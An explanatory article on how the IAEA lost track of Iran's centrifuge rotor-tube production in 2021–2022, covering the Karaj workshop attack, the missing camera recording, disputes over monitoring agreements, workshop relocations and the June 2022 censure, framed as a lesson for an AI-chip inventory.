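# How the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production, 2021–2022, and what it means for counting AI chips

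## What the IAEA was tracking, and how

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries' nuclear programmes to check that they stay peaceful. Most of that work concerns uranium and plutonium. In Iran, from January 2016 to February 2021, the agency also counted the parts Iran used to build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It does not normally count these parts. Its authority to do so in Iran came from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal that Iran reached in 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

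The IAEA's count of Iran's centrifuges depended on a continuous record of what Iran's workshops produced. The IAEA lost that continuity in two stages, first when a workshop at Karaj was attacked in June 2021 and then when all 27 JCPOA cameras were removed in June 2022. It now says it cannot restore the record. An international inventory of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, would need a very similar record.

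### Rotor tubes and bellows

Mined uranium is almost entirely the isotope U-238, with a little of the lighter U-235, which most reactors and uranium bombs need. Enriching uranium means raising the share of U-235. A gas centrifuge does this with uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive compound that turns to gas when heated. The gas goes into a thin cylinder that spins at very high speed inside a casing. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas closer to the middle slightly richer in U-235. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators pipe many together into cascades, often of 160 to 175 machines in Iran's plants.

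The spinning cylinder is called the rotor, and its wall is made of one or more rotor tubes. A longer, faster rotor separates better, but it is also more likely to break apart as it accelerates, because it bends and shakes at certain speeds. To reduce this risk, designers join short tubes with bellows, which are flexible joints that let the rotor flex slightly. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) describes how the design varies across Iran's models. The IR-1, the oldest and most numerous, has aluminium tubes 40 cm long and 10.5 cm across, with bellows of maraging steel, a high-strength alloy. The IR-2m has two carbon-fibre tubes joined by a steel bellows, and the IR-4 is nearly identical but has a carbon-fibre bellows. Short models such as the IR-6s have a single tube and no bellows, so a count of bellows alone would miss them.

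Rotor tubes are a good basis for counting centrifuges because every machine needs at least one, and tubes made to centrifuge tolerances have very few other uses. Most other centrifuge parts, such as vacuum pumps, valves and steel pipe, have many ordinary industrial uses. The number of rotor tubes puts a ceiling on the number of machines. If Iran had 1,000 tubes for the IR-2m, which uses two per machine, and no way of making more unobserved, it could have at most 500 IR-2ms. An inspector who trusted the tube count could rule out any more without searching the country. The true number would be lower, because rotors crash and workshops spoil tubes.

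That matters most for secret plants. Voûte and Lincy distinguish "breakout", a rush to make weapon-grade uranium at known plants, from "sneakout", in which Iran would make it at hidden ones. Inspectors who visit the known plants have a fair chance of noticing a breakout. They have much less information about a hidden plant, and better centrifuges allow that plant to be smaller. Separation capacity is measured in separative work units (SWU). An IR-1 produces about 0.8 SWU a year, while outside experts estimate 3 to 4 for the IR-2m and IR-4. A hidden plant full of IR-2ms would therefore need only a quarter or a fifth as many machines for the same output. Iran claims 10 SWU a year for the newer IR-6, but its claims for the IR-2m and IR-4 are well above the outside estimates.

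The tubes are hard to make because the rotor has to balance almost perfectly and the material has to be both light and very strong. Metal tubes are made on flow-forming machines, which press the metal thin over a mandrel (a shaped core). Carbon-fibre tubes are made on filament-winding machines, which wrap the fibre around a mandrel. In 2011 a United Nations panel listed "choke point" items that Iran still had to buy abroad, including materials for centrifuges. Voûte and Lincy think most of these are probably no longer choke points, because Iran's own industry has improved. If they are right, tracking imports no longer gives a reliable count, and the only good place to count is the workshop that houses the small set of specialised machines that shape the tubes.

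### What ordinary safeguards leave out

The IAEA has no general right to enter that workshop. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and each signs an agreement setting out the details. *Containment and Surveillance* (Richter, 2008) found that the treaty language focuses on nuclear material throughout. Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium and compare the result with the operator's records to check whether any is missing. An unused rotor tube contains no uranium, so it never appears in those records.

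Inspectors kept visiting Iran's enrichment halls after the JCPOA measures had stopped, because those halls contain uranium, and they could still verify the centrifuges there. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that in late August 2021 they verified 30 cascades of IR-1s, six of IR-2ms and two of IR-4s in Iran's main plant at Natanz. But a centrifuge that Iran has built and put in a crate, or moved to a building it never declared, falls outside the safeguards agreement until someone brings uranium to it or starts work on a plant to house it.

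The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access, requires a state to report where it makes rotor tubes and on what scale. It does not provide for a tube-by-tube count or for cameras on the production line, and Iran applied it only provisionally, as one of its JCPOA commitments. Before the JCPOA, inspectors regularly visited Iran's rotor workshops under a 2013 interim deal, but these visits were also voluntary. A UN Security Council document (2016) lists this "managed access" among the steps Iran had taken.

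The whole system for counting tubes therefore depended on the JCPOA and could end with it. In February 2021, Iran announced that it would stop a list of "voluntary transparency measures", including modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires early notice of new nuclear facilities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that this rule was a legal obligation under the safeguards agreement and that Iran could not suspend it on its own. The agreement contained no comparable clause that he could cite for monitoring centrifuge parts.

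### Paragraphs 80.1 and 80.2

The JCPOA's rules on centrifuge parts take up less than a page of its Annex I, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) reproduces in full. Paragraph 79 commits Iran and the IAEA to "containment and surveillance" of rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years, which means using seals, cameras and similar devices to show whether anyone moved or used something between inspections. Paragraph 80 splits this monitoring into two parts.

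Paragraph 80.1 deals with the stock:

1. Iran gives the IAEA an initial inventory of every rotor tube and bellows it has.
2. Iran reports each later change to that inventory.
3. The IAEA checks the inventory by counting and numbering the items, and by containment and surveillance. The check extends to tubes and bellows already inside centrifuges, old or new.

Paragraph 80.2 requires Iran to declare every location where it makes tubes or bellows, and every flow-forming machine, filament-winding machine and mandrel it uses to make them. The IAEA may monitor this equipment continuously to verify that Iran uses it to make centrifuges only for the purposes the deal allows.

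The two halves fit together as simple bookkeeping:

*stock today = verified starting stock + tubes made since − tubes destroyed since*

Paragraph 80.1 supplies the starting stock and Iran's own statement of the changes. Iran has a reason to under-report production if it wants centrifuges that nobody knows about, and paragraph 80.2 gives the IAEA an independent check on the production figure. This check covers only equipment that Iran declares, so the cameras would miss a filament-winding machine in an undeclared building, and the IAEA would have to find it by other means.

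According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Iran agreed to cut its IR-1 centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to about 6,100 and to store the excess under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran was to replace broken IR-1s from the store, and could build new ones only once the store had fallen to 500 machines or fewer. From the end of the agreement's eighth year, it could also make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, at first without rotors. With so little production allowed, a busy production line would have stood out on camera.

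Soon after the JCPOA took effect on 16 January 2016, Iran gave the IAEA information on its production and inventory of rotor tubes and bellows, and the agency verified it, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA issues first Iran verification report*. Monitoring under the deal then ran for five years.

From 2019, Iran stepped back from its commitments in stages. It used the declared equipment to make parts for cascades that the deal did not allow, and it wound some rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the IAEA had not continuously monitored. These steps breached the deal, but they did not make the IAEA lose count of the centrifuges, which happened later. The cameras still recorded the machines that made the tubes, and inspectors still saw the recordings.

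### Baseline and continuity of knowledge

Such a count needs what inspectors call a baseline and continuity of knowledge. The baseline is the verified starting inventory against which they check all later changes. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken, checkable record of the items or activities since then, which lets inspectors rely on the earlier count instead of starting again.

According to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, a standard use of seals and cameras is to confirm that a verified inventory has not changed, which reduces the need to measure it again. For example, an inspector might count 1,000 numbered rotor tubes in a storeroom with one door, then lock and seal the door. The baseline is then 1,000. If the inspector returns six months later and finds the seal intact and the walls sound, they can report 1,000 tubes without recounting them.

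If the seal is broken, the inspector can no longer rely on the old count alone, but can open the room and check the tubes against the list of serial numbers to see which are missing. A month-long gap in the record of a workshop that makes new tubes is harder to repair, because there is no list of what the workshop made that month. A recount covers only the tubes the owner chooses to show, so it can't establish whether there were others.

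Inspectors therefore rely on the cameras more than they usually would. Richter and the glossary both describe containment and surveillance as auxiliary to measuring nuclear material. According to the glossary, when a seal or camera shows something odd, inspectors resolve it by verifying the material itself. They have no equally good second method for newly made rotor tubes.

### How the cameras and seals work

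An IAEA surveillance camera takes still pictures at intervals, and can also take one when the scene changes. Under the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, the interval must be much shorter than the shortest time in which someone could remove an item, and any item that moves should appear in at least two pictures so that a reviewer can tell which way it went. The camera saves its images to a removable card or disk, or sends them by cable to a recording unit that is easier to reach. On one older model, a two-gigabyte card held up to 150,000 images, enough for about 104 days at one picture a minute.

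The newer model, which the IAEA began to install in 2012 and expected to have in place everywhere by about 2020, can take a picture every second. The cameras in Iran in 2021 were probably this model. Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes how the camera protects its images. It first computes a digital signature for each picture from the picture itself and a secret key that only that camera holds. If someone alters or swaps the picture, the signature no longer matches. The camera then encrypts the picture, so that only someone with the right key can view it, and stores it on a memory card inside the housing.

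Forcing the housing open triggers a mechanism that destroys the keys inside, and without them an intruder cannot produce new pictures that would pass as genuine. A break-in also leaves the IAEA worse off, because under its own rules it cannot use data from a camera whose secure parts someone has compromised.

Seals also work by leaving evidence of tampering. The most common type is a metal cap closed over the ends of a wire. The inside of each cap has random scratches and smears of solder, which the IAEA photographs before use. When an inspector brings the seal back to Vienna, staff compare the marks with the photograph, which lets them detect a substitute cap. Electronic seals send a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second, and log the date, time and duration of every opening.

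These devices make it very hard to tamper with a record secretly, but they don't keep anyone out or stop someone from destroying a record or carrying it away. The handbook states explicitly that seals provide no physical protection, and camera housings provide little. A gap in the record can also occur without anyone causing it, for example if the lights in the room fail for so long that the pictures show nothing useful.

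Where a host country agrees, the images also travel to Vienna over an encrypted link, and the card in the camera serves as the backup. Around 2010, some 140 of the agency's roughly 400 surveillance systems had such a link. The cameras in Iran did not. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran-style nuke monitoring camera* reports that Grossi showed journalists a similar camera in December 2021 and told them it was "not connected" to any network. He was responding to Iranian suspicions that hackers had used the cameras to help the Karaj attackers. The JCPOA had not promised a link to Vienna either. Its paragraph 67.1 covered automatic collection of readings from measuring devices, but the readings were to go to IAEA working space inside each nuclear site.

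The IAEA's standard practice is to service isolated cameras, and any other equipment that does not regularly transmit data to Vienna, at least every three months. At each visit, inspectors check the equipment and replace the card or disk that holds the recording. A connected system sends data on its condition every night, so technicians learn quickly of a dead battery or a blocked lens. If an isolated camera fails the day after a service visit, the IAEA may not find out for almost three months, and it will have no recording from that time.

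The other weakness is that the recording exists only where the host can reach it. The newer system keeps one copy in the camera and others in a cabinet elsewhere on the site. These duplicates help when a card fails, but a fire or a bomb could destroy them all. For hard-to-reach nuclear material, the IAEA often pairs two devices so that no single fault or act of tampering can disable both, and copies kept at the same site do not meet that standard. Storing the copies farther apart would not help if the host refused to let inspectors in. A data link to Vienna would at least let the IAEA keep everything recorded before the refusal, including footage since the last visit that it could otherwise lose.

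### February 2021

Iran stopped carrying out the JCPOA's monitoring measures on 23 February 2021, under a law passed by its parliament. It no longer declared how many rotor tubes and bellows it made or held, and no longer let inspectors see the recordings. Two days earlier, Grossi had reached a temporary agreement with Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. For up to three months, the cameras would keep running and inspectors would keep servicing them, but the recordings would stay in Iran under IAEA seal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the purpose was to let the agency use the stored data to recover continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the deal. Inspectors would then watch the recordings from the missing months and update the count. Until then they had no figure for the stock, and any future figure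 depended on memory cards they could not yet read.

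## The attack on the Karaj workshop and the missing recording

On 24 May 2021, as the three-month arrangement from February was expiring, Grossi and Salehi agreed to extend it by one month. Four days later, Iran told the IAEA that it had not extended the arrangement and had only decided to keep the recordings for up to another month instead of erasing them. Grossi wrote on 17 June to ask what would happen when the month ended, but received no reply. The Karaj workshop was attacked on 23 June, one day before the month ended.

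### The attack and the four cameras

The workshop in Karaj, about 40 km northwest of Tehran, was part of a complex belonging to TESA, the Iran Centrifuge Technology Company. It made rotor tubes and bellows, and the IAEA had four cameras inside.

Iran at first suggested that it had foiled a sabotage plot, according to Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021). An Israeli group called The Intel Lab then posted satellite images showing pieces of the roof missing, and Iranian officials acknowledged damage to the building without giving details. The Times of Israel's *IAEA says its equipment in Iran was damaged in blast* describes the attack as a reported drone strike. Iran blames Israel, and many observers also believe Israel was responsible, but it has not claimed the attack.

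Iran took down all four cameras after the attack. On 9 July the IAEA asked to check their condition, but Iran did not answer. The agency asked again on 12 August and said it was essential to have cameras running in the workshop before Iran resumed making rotor tubes and bellows there.

In September, Mohammad Eslami, who had succeeded Salehi as head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, publicly gave two reasons for removing the cameras. According to The Independent's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras* (2021), he said that the cameras were unnecessary because the other parties to the JCPOA had not kept their commitments, and that "terrorist operations" had damaged them. The first reason applied equally to every other JCPOA camera in Iran, and Iran left those in place. The damage better explains why Iran removed these four, although it doesn't explain why Iran included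 the ones that still looked intact.

On 30 August, Iran offered to let inspectors look at the cameras at the atomic energy organisation's premises. The IAEA also asked to remove the storage media that held the recordings and leave them in Iran under IAEA seal.

Inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, more than ten weeks after the attack. One was in pieces, one was badly damaged and two appeared intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from the last three and sealed them without examining them further. The remains of the other camera did not include its storage medium or recording unit. Two days later, the IAEA wrote to Iran asking it to find both parts and explain why they were missing.

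The IAEA said it had recovered the recording media from three cameras, but it could not tell whether the data on them was readable until Iran let it open them. The blast could have corrupted the recording in the badly damaged camera, and nobody outside Iran would know. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) went further than the IAEA in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, writing that the agency had recovered data from all three.

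### Which weeks the missing recording covered

The IAEA replaces the storage medium at every service visit, so the missing one should hold only what the camera recorded after the last visit. In August, Grossi told Iran that the three-month service limit would run out around the 24th, which puts the last visit around 24 May. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* also dates the last change of storage to the 24 May extension.

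The missing recording therefore probably covered the period from about 24 May to 23 June 2021. Inspectors would already have removed and sealed the recordings from February to May.

These dates are an inference from the service schedule, and two sources may conflict with them. *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Davenport, 2021) and *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) both state that inspectors had not had access to Karaj since February. They probably mean access for inspections, because the February arrangement still allowed maintenance visits. If inspectors had not been able to service the cameras in May either, the missing recording could go back as far as February and cover four months. That seems unlikely, since the IAEA complained in detail about the missed service in August and its September report contains no similar complaint about May.

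The other three cameras were in the same workshop that month. Their recordings could make up for some of the loss if they are readable and the cameras' views overlapped. The IAEA did not say in its September report which machines each camera faced. If only the fourth camera had a clear view of a filament-winding machine, for example, inspectors might not be able to tell how many tubes that machine made, even with perfect recordings from the other three.

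### The argument over "identified equipment"

By early September the service deadline had passed at every site covered by the arrangement, not just Karaj, and Iran had given only informal indications that the cameras were still running. Grossi flew to Tehran and on 12 September issued a joint statement with Eslami. Albright and colleagues think Iran agreed to it to prevent a critical resolution at the IAEA Board of Governors meeting that began the next day.

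The joint statement permits inspectors to "service the identified equipment and replace their storage media". The media would stay in Iran under the seals of both the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organisation, so that neither could open them without the other finding out. The two sides would agree on the method and timing. The statement does not mention Karaj, and no list of the identified equipment came with it.

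On 16 September the IAEA asked Iran to help it replace the four Karaj cameras during the coming service visits. From 20 to 22 September, inspectors serviced equipment and replaced storage media everywhere necessary except the Karaj workshop. The agency sent three more letters about the workshop in three days. In the last, it told Iran that inspectors would install cameras if the workshop was ready to operate, or otherwise confirm that refurbishment was still under way and production had not restarted. They arrived on 26 September and Iran turned them away. Grossi reported the same day that the refusal was contrary to the joint statement.

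Iran replied that it had never agreed to include Karaj. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the complex was still under security and judicial investigation, so its equipment was not due for servicing. He said this was why the statement used the phrase "identified equipment" (Euronews, 2021), and that Iran had made the exclusion clear in discussions in Tehran and Vienna.

The IAEA disputes this. In its November report, *Vérification et contrôle en République islamique d'Iran* (2021), it dates Iran's first mention of the exclusion to 27 September, the day after inspectors arrived at the gate. It also maintains that Grossi and Eslami's exchanges had made clear that the agreement covered every site.

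Iran set out its case more fully in a note of 28 October, which the agency circulated to member states and appears in Russian as IAEA's *Сообщение Постоянного представительства Исламской Республики Иран при Агентстве* (2021). Iran repeated that it had stressed the exclusion on 12 September itself. It also argued that the statement covered "servicing" equipment, and that installing new cameras in place of broken ones is "replacing" it. Inspectors had serviced 18 cameras, so Iran considered its promise kept. It described its cooperation as voluntary and not legally required.

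The statement's wording gives some support to Iran's position. It expressly allows inspectors to replace only storage media, and the word "identified" suggests that the two sides had particular equipment in mind. It also doesn't name Karaj, as a careful drafter would have done if they wanted new cameras there.

But other evidence favours the IAEA on what the two men had agreed. Albright and colleagues report that Grossi said publicly on 12 September, before the dispute began, that Iran would permit new cameras at Karaj. Iran then did not formally reply to the agency's letters of 22, 23 and 24 September, although it could have told the agency before the trip that Karaj was excluded.

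Iran's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. Gharibabadi said that equipment related to the Karaj complex was excluded. The October note then cited inspectors' servicing of one undamaged camera at the complex as proof of Iran's compliance. This was probably a fifth camera outside the workshop, since Iran described the other four as damaged and the IAEA said only that it could not enter the workshop. If so, the investigation had not closed the whole complex to inspectors, and Iran had to rely on the distinction between servicing equipment and replacing it.

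Without a record of the conversation in Tehran, we cannot rule out an honest misunderstanding. Grossi had hurriedly secured a short, vague text, which Iran could interpret narrowly without immediate consequences. The IAEA asked for access to the workshop twice more in October, and Iran refused both times for the same reasons.

### Did the cameras help the attackers?

In its October note, Iran said that its security and judicial authorities were investigating, among other things, whether "terrorists" had used the agency's cameras to attack the complex. The note included no evidence for this suspicion. IAEA equipment is legally immune from searches and court proceedings unless the agency waives that immunity, so Iran asked for a waiver to let its investigators use the cameras.

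AFP's *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack* (2021) reports that Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea. He reasoned in his November report that the cameras are commercially available models that the agency checks on delivery and keeps under its control from then on. He refused to waive their immunity but offered to let Iranian officials examine them with inspectors present.

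At his December press conference, Grossi called the allegation "absurd". The main point in his favour is that the cameras were not networked, so a hacker abroad could not have watched the workshop through them. Someone would have needed physical access to a camera or its storage.

The claim that the cameras remained under the agency's control is a little too strong, because between service visits they sat for months in an Iranian building with no inspector present. Their tamper-evident housings were still good protection against the secret modification Iran suspected, and Iran could reach the hardware more easily than any foreign saboteur could.

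Iran later let the IAEA put cameras back in the same workshop. It probably would not have done so if its investigators had found that the old cameras had been used to guide the attack.

### The report of 170 centrifuges

Iran may have been making centrifuges while the two sides argued. On 16 November 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that Karaj had resumed work in August and had since made parts for about 170 advanced centrifuges. According to Masterson's account of the article, production sped up in November. The newspaper also reported no evidence that Iran had diverted the machines to a secret site.

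If this is right, the workshop restarted the same month the IAEA asked Iran to wait for new cameras. It would have been running for several weeks when inspectors arrived on 26 September hoping to confirm it was still closed.

The figure is weakly sourced. The newspaper attributed it to officials, and Davenport and Masterson both repeat it without offering a second source. The IAEA could not confirm that production had restarted, let alone how much Iran had made.

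Evidence from Fordow, an enrichment plant that inspectors could still visit, provides some indirect support. At the end of August, it held ten IR-6 centrifuges in its two planned IR-6 cascades. By 9 November, according to Albright and colleagues, one cascade had 166 IR-6s and the other had 23. This increase of 179 in about ten weeks is close to the reported number. When a journalist asked Grossi whether the new Fordow centrifuges came from Karaj, he replied that "it would be a logical conclusion".

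Grossi's answer was a deduction. Treating Fordow as confirmation has at least two problems. Iran could have built some of the IR-6s there from rotor tubes it already had, and the IAEA couldn't rule this out because it had had no figure for Iran's stock since February. The officials might also have worked out their number from the Fordow installations, in which case the installations can't independently confirm it. The report is good evidence that the workshop was running again, but weak evidence of how much it made.

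The number is also of limited use for finding missing centrifuges. Inspectors can count the centrifuges at Fordow, so if Karaj made parts for 170 machines and all of them went there, none are missing. The worry is that the workshop may have made parts for other machines, which the figure doesn't cover. The figure also stops in mid-November, more than a month before the cameras came back.

### The December agreement

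Grossi returned to Tehran on 23 November and met Eslami and the foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian. The talks were inconclusive. Grossi said the next day that the IAEA was "close" to being unable to maintain continuity of knowledge.

Pressure on Iran was also growing. Talks on reviving the JCPOA restarted in Vienna on 29 November, and the United States said it would call a special meeting of the IAEA's board if the dispute was not resolved by the end of the year. Masterson describes this as a meeting to censure Iran.

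On 15 December, Grossi and Eslami reached an agreement that was much more specific than the September statement. As the IAEA set it out, the agency would:

- show Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera, with its technical documents, on 19 December, with inspectors present
- reinstall cameras in the Karaj workshop before the end of December, on a date to be agreed
- continue working with Iran on separate, unresolved questions about its nuclear declarations.

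This time the text named Karaj and used the word "replace", which closed both loopholes Iran had relied on. Iran could address its suspicions by inspecting a sample camera, without the waiver that Grossi had refused. Grossi said that other countries also routinely check cameras before installation, according to Iran International.

Iran presented the agreement as a voluntary gesture. ISNA's *Iran voluntarily allows IAEA to replace its damaged cameras with new ones* (2021) attributed the agreement to completed security and judicial checks on the damaged cameras and to steps by the IAEA to condemn the attack. Iran had complained in October that the agency had failed to condemn three acts of sabotage against Iranian nuclear sites in two years.

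Both sides kept to the schedule. Iranian officials examined the sample on 19 December. By the end of the month, inspectors had installed new cameras at Karaj and replaced the storage media in all the JCPOA cameras, according to the IAEA's March 2022 report, published in French as *Vérification et contrôle en République islamique d’Iran*.

The agreement did not give the IAEA any recordings. Those from the new cameras went into sealed storage in Iran like the rest. The agreement also did not resolve the question of the missing storage medium, and Grossi acknowledged two days later that he and Iran had reached no understanding about it.

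### What happened to the missing recording

Iran says the attack destroyed the missing recording. Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site* reports that an unnamed official at the atomic energy organisation said so on 17 December, and the organisation repeated it in a statement the next day. The explanation is plausible on its face. The explosion was strong enough to wreck one camera, badly damage another and open the roof, and a fire or blast could easily ruin a small memory card.

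The IAEA's November report said the remains under seal included pieces of the camera but no fragments of the recording unit or the storage medium. When asked whether the storage unit could have vanished in the attack, Grossi replied, "We have doubts about that," and called its disappearance "very strange", according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear chief casts doubt on missing Iran data*.

The absence of fragments would be stronger evidence if inspectors had searched the workshop, but they never saw the scene. Iranian staff picked up the remains, moved them to another site and showed them to inspectors ten weeks later. No documented chain of custody shows who held the remains, or where, during those weeks. A crew clearing the wrecked workshop could have thrown the broken recorder out with the rubble. In that case, Iran's account would be essentially true, and there would have been no fragments to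 show inspectors.

Iranian investigators may instead have taken the recorder as evidence. They were examining whether the cameras had played a part in the attack, and had an obvious reason to want the recorder from the camera nearest the damage. Iran's request to waive the cameras' immunity shows that it hoped to use them in the case. But no Iranian official has said that investigators have the recorder, and the atomic energy organisation's statement that sabotage destroyed the records contradicts this explanation. December would have been a natural time to return the recorder, since Iran announced then that the checks on the cameras were complete, but Sawt Beirut International reports that the footage was still missing in early 2022.

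The most serious possibility is that Iran withheld or destroyed the recording to hide what it showed. Iran controlled the evidence throughout, kept inspectors from the cameras until September and from the workshop until December, and apparently restarted production in the meantime. A government that wanted a secret stock of centrifuges would benefit from a gap in the record of the workshop that made them.

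Yet withholding one recording would have been an odd way to conceal production. Iran handed over the storage media from the three other cameras, which had been in the same room in the same month, so the plan would have worked only if those cameras missed the production or their recordings were unreadable. Iran also had no urgent need to get rid of anything, because it already held all the recordings and had promised to release them only if the JCPOA was revived. The plan would also have depended on an attack that nobody in Iran had planned, which would have had to damage the right camera or at least provide an excuse for the missing recording.

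On this evidence, the recording seems most likely to have been lost in the blast or the clear-up, mainly because this doesn't require Iran to have hidden one recording while handing over three. But that is little more than a guess. The IAEA's question on 6 September was reasonable, but it had no way to check an answer that the attack had destroyed the recording.

### Three gaps in the Karaj record

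The missing recording accounts for only a small part of what the IAEA could not see at Karaj in 2021, though it received most of the attention.

| Gap | Period | Could the IAEA still fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| One camera's missing recording | Probably about 24 May to 23 June 2021 | Only if the storage medium turns up in readable condition |
| No cameras in the workshop | Late June to late December 2021 | Not from video, because none exists |
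| Recordings under seal in Iran | From 23 February 2021, except while there were no cameras | Yes, if Iran releases them and they are readable |

The six months without cameras are the largest permanent gap in the record. Even an honest and complete explanation of the missing storage medium would not fill it. This was also the gap Iran could most easily have avoided, since it refused new cameras in September and October, even though it did not choose the attack on its workshop. If the press account is right, Iran was also making centrifuge parts at the time.

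The obstacle to using the sealed recordings was more political than technical. In March 2022 the IAEA still assumed that Iran would store them and hand them over if it returned to the JCPOA. Iran never released them. If it had, inspectors could have followed production at Karaj up to the attack, with some uncertainty about the final month, but they would still have had no footage from then until the end of December.

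## New workshops and the removal of 27 cameras

The replacement cameras at Karaj recorded for only three to five weeks. On 19 January 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it would move production of rotor tubes and bellows from Karaj to a new location in Esfahan, in central Iran, and that the agency could adjust its monitoring. Inspectors put seals on all the production machines in the Karaj workshop on 22 January and then took down the cameras. Two days later they set up cameras in a new workshop at Esfahan.

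### Where the machines went

The Karaj machines ended up at Natanz, although Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2022) had written in February, in *Where are Iran's new centrifuge manufacturing capabilities?*, that Iran had moved its manufacturing capabilities to Esfahan. Iran told the IAEA on 4 April that it had moved all the machines to a location at the Natanz site. Inspectors checked the same day and found every machine still under seal, which meant that none was operating.

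Iran asked for cameras on 9 April. By 12 April, inspectors had installed them and removed the seals, and on 13 April Iran said the machines would start operating that day. The IAEA attributed this statement to Iran and did not claim that inspectors had seen the machines running.

Esfahan therefore probably had a separate set of machines, unless Iran took some out of Karaj before inspectors sealed the machines there. The IAEA did not report where the Esfahan machines came from. If both workshops ran, Iran may have been able to make more rotor tubes than before the attack. The IAEA could not check this. In early April it still did not know whether Esfahan had begun production, because the recordings from its cameras there were in sealed storage.

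### How many workshops there were

The IAEA's reports are inconsistent about where the new workshops were. In its report of 9 June 2022, the IAEA first mentions two new workshops "at Esfahan and Natanz", but then describes inspectors removing cameras from two workshops at Esfahan. Its longer September report lists one new location at Esfahan, with cameras from January, and one new workshop at Natanz, with cameras from April.

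Iran most likely opened two new workshops, one at Esfahan and one at Natanz. The mention of a second workshop at Esfahan may be a drafting error. It could also refer to an older workshop that already had JCPOA cameras, since the cameras were removed on 9 June and inspectors removed other equipment at Natanz a day later.

Two other places are easy to confuse with these. According to the IAEA, Iran used a workshop at Natanz from January 2021 for mechanical testing (spinning centrifuges without uranium). The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025) notes that the Tehran Research Centre had made and tested advanced rotors.

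In late April, Grossi said the new Natanz workshop was in one of the halls of the underground Fuel Enrichment Plant, the site's main enrichment plant, according to Reuters' *Iran set up centrifuge-parts workshop underground at Natanz, IAEA says* (2022). The Esfahan workshop's location was not public at the time. Albright and colleagues considered the city's main nuclear site, a tunnel complex under a nearby mountain, and two industrial sites as possible locations. One of the industrial sites had earlier worked on centrifuges. In June 2025, Israel hit a centrifuge workshop in Esfahan that had once had JCPOA cameras. It was probably the same workshop.

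Fear of another attack is a plausible reason for both moves. Attackers had hit the centrifuge assembly centre at Natanz in July 2020, a year before the attack on Karaj. In April 2021, according to Albright and colleagues, Salehi said that Iran was working around the clock to move its sensitive halls "into the heart of the mountain near Natanz". Iran also told the IAEA about both new workshops and let it install cameras, which it probably would not have done if it had moved to hide the machines.

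### What inspectors had to verify at each move

When a production line moves to a new workshop, keeping the cameras working is no longer enough. Inspectors also have to show that the machines made nothing between the last picture in the old workshop and the first picture in the new one.

The inspectors handled the machines from Karaj well. They attached seals before taking down the cameras, and at Natanz they had new cameras ready before removing the seals. No machine should have been able to run for even an hour without a seal or a camera on it. Seals alone covered the 80 days in between, when Iran moved the machines to another site and didn't tell the agency until they had arrived. Intact seals are good evidence that the machines stayed idle along the way.

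The procedure still depended on inspectors reaching Karaj before the machines left, matching every machine at Natanz to one they had sealed, and placing the new cameras to cover the whole production line in an unfamiliar room. If they had found a broken seal on arrival, they would have had to account for up to 80 days of possible production.

The machines at Esfahan were harder to verify, because they had apparently not come from the sealed set. Cameras installed on 24 January could not show what the machines had done before then. According to Murphy (2022), in *Iran Moves Centrifuge Parts Production Out Of Disputed Workshop, IAEA Says*, the agency reported that production had not begun by that date. It is much harder for inspectors to establish that a machine was idle in the past than to see that it is idle on the day they visit.

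Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data* reports that Iran's acting envoy to the IAEA, Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, confirmed in April that Iran was keeping the recordings from the new cameras on the same terms as those from the old ones. The new cameras ran on those terms for about two months at Natanz and about four and a half months at Esfahan.

### The censure of June 2022

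This arrangement ended because of a dispute, unrelated to centrifuge workshops, over three places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites: Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. IAEA inspectors had found particles of processed uranium at all three. According to the Arms Control Association, the agency was investigating activities from before 2003, when Iran had a nuclear weapons programme. The evidence suggested, for example, that Varamin had housed a small plant for processing uranium ore, and that Iran had later moved material and equipment from there to Turquzabad.

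Iran suggested that saboteurs might have contaminated the sites, but gave no evidence. On 30 May, Grossi reported that Iran's explanations were "not technically credible". The sites were a more serious legal matter than the cameras, because the safeguards agreement requires Iran to declare its nuclear material whether or not the JCPOA is in force.

On 8 June, the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution that France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had proposed. Thirty of its 35 members voted for it, Russia and China voted against, and India, Libya and Pakistan abstained, according to Iran International's *IAEA Resolution Critical Of Iran Passes Overwhelmingly* (2022). In the resolution, the IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the board imposed no penalty, but it expressed "profound concern" and called on Iran to resolve the questions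 urgently. It also noted Grossi's conclusion that the agency could not confirm that Iran's declarations were correct and complete.

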